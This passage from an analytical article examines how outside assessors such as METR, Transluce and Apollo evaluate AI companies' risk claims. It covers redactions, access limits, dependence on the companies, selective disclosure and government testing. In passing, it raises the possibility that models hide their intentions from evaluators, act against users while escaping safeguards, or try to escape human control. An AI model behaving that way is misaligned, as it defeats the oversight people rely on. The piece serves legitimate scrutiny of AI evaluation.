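| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to that of the company's own risk team | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Defined access covering training, evaluations and internal use |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

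The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for an upper bound, because these may be the most capable models a company has. Transluce and Apollo are studying alignment rather than capability, but their work can still affect an upper bound. For example, if Apollo found that models hid their intentions from evaluators, low scores on OpenAI's capability tests would be less convincing.

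OpenAI's terms with Transluce include two useful protections. The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know what it was unable to examine.

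Those gaps may be large. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed its project, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If the result is inconclusive for this reason, it shouldn't count as evidence that the models are safe.

### Why companies redact

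Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October announcement, Anthropic also said that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

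Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. If a training method has doubled one company's pace, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, so the company has a safety reason to keep it secret. It also has a commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

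The safety reason for withholding information is stronger for methods than for results, because a competitor could learn a lot from a description of how Anthropic trains its models but very little from the number 1.97. METR published that number in November. If Anthropic had included it in the public report in August, readers would have known almost three months earlier how close the company was to its threshold.

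METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz thinks METR was allowed to present only part of the evidence, and that the full evidence makes a stronger case. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence may therefore add uncertainty to the conclusion as well as support for it.

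A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly "verify" or "audit", and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. While a financial auditor checks accounts against shared rules, METR had to choose its own measures of acceleration and decide how much weight to give each, so another team with the same data might have reached a different answer.

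### Dependence, selection and prior views

An assessor that relies on a company's goodwill may hold back criticism. METR was unusually open about this in the Frontier Risk Report. It said its need for good working relationships had influenced the offer of a silent exit and led it to set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stood by its conclusions.

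METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the companies they evaluate financially or operationally, and METR could not do this kind of work without the companies' data, models and tokens. A company that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next one.

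It is unclear which result a company would prefer. During METR's assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also bring stricter regulation or trigger costly safeguards under the company's own policy. Readers therefore can't correct for the company's interests just by raising or lowering the estimate.

Selective disclosure can mislead an assessor even when every figure is accurate. Suppose a company has ten measures of its research pace, half showing 1.5 times the old rate and half showing 2.5 times. The average is 2, but an assessor who sees all five low ones and only one high one gets an average of about 1.7. Interviews help, because staff may mention data that the company didn't offer. Mowshowitz has a similar reservation in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where he finds the August document moderately encouraging,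 provided that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

Assessors also bring their own expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the team was surprised by its findings, it is less likely to have read its own view into the data. But METR staff had already disagreed over Kwa's estimate of how much AI helped Anthropic's researchers, so they did not all start from the same position. Prior views probably matter most for the guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because no measurement produces that figure directly.

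Using more than one assessor would help with several of these problems. If two teams with different expectations examined the same records and agreed, readers would have less reason to suspect the judgement of either. But the teams could still agree on the wrong answer if both saw only what the company chose to show them.

### Government testers

Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, usually through voluntary arrangements with the companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had worked with both countries' AI safety institutes as well as METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release.

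Testing an early version of a model gives an institute more time and may reveal abilities that later training hides. But testing one model can't show whether a company has met Anthropic's pace condition. An institute would need the kind of records METR saw at Anthropic to determine that. The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, works with METR, so the two can share methods, but each has to obtain its own access.

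The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* bluntly criticized official testing in its title. A public institute has one advantage over a nonprofit because it doesn't need companies to supply its budget or computing power, but it still needs their cooperation unless the law gives it a right to their data.

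Unlike METR, Congress can subpoena Anthropic. The writer Kelsey Piper has suggested that it do so, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He thinks lawmakers should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could produce evidence that Anthropic would not volunteer, but Congress would need its own experts to interpret it.
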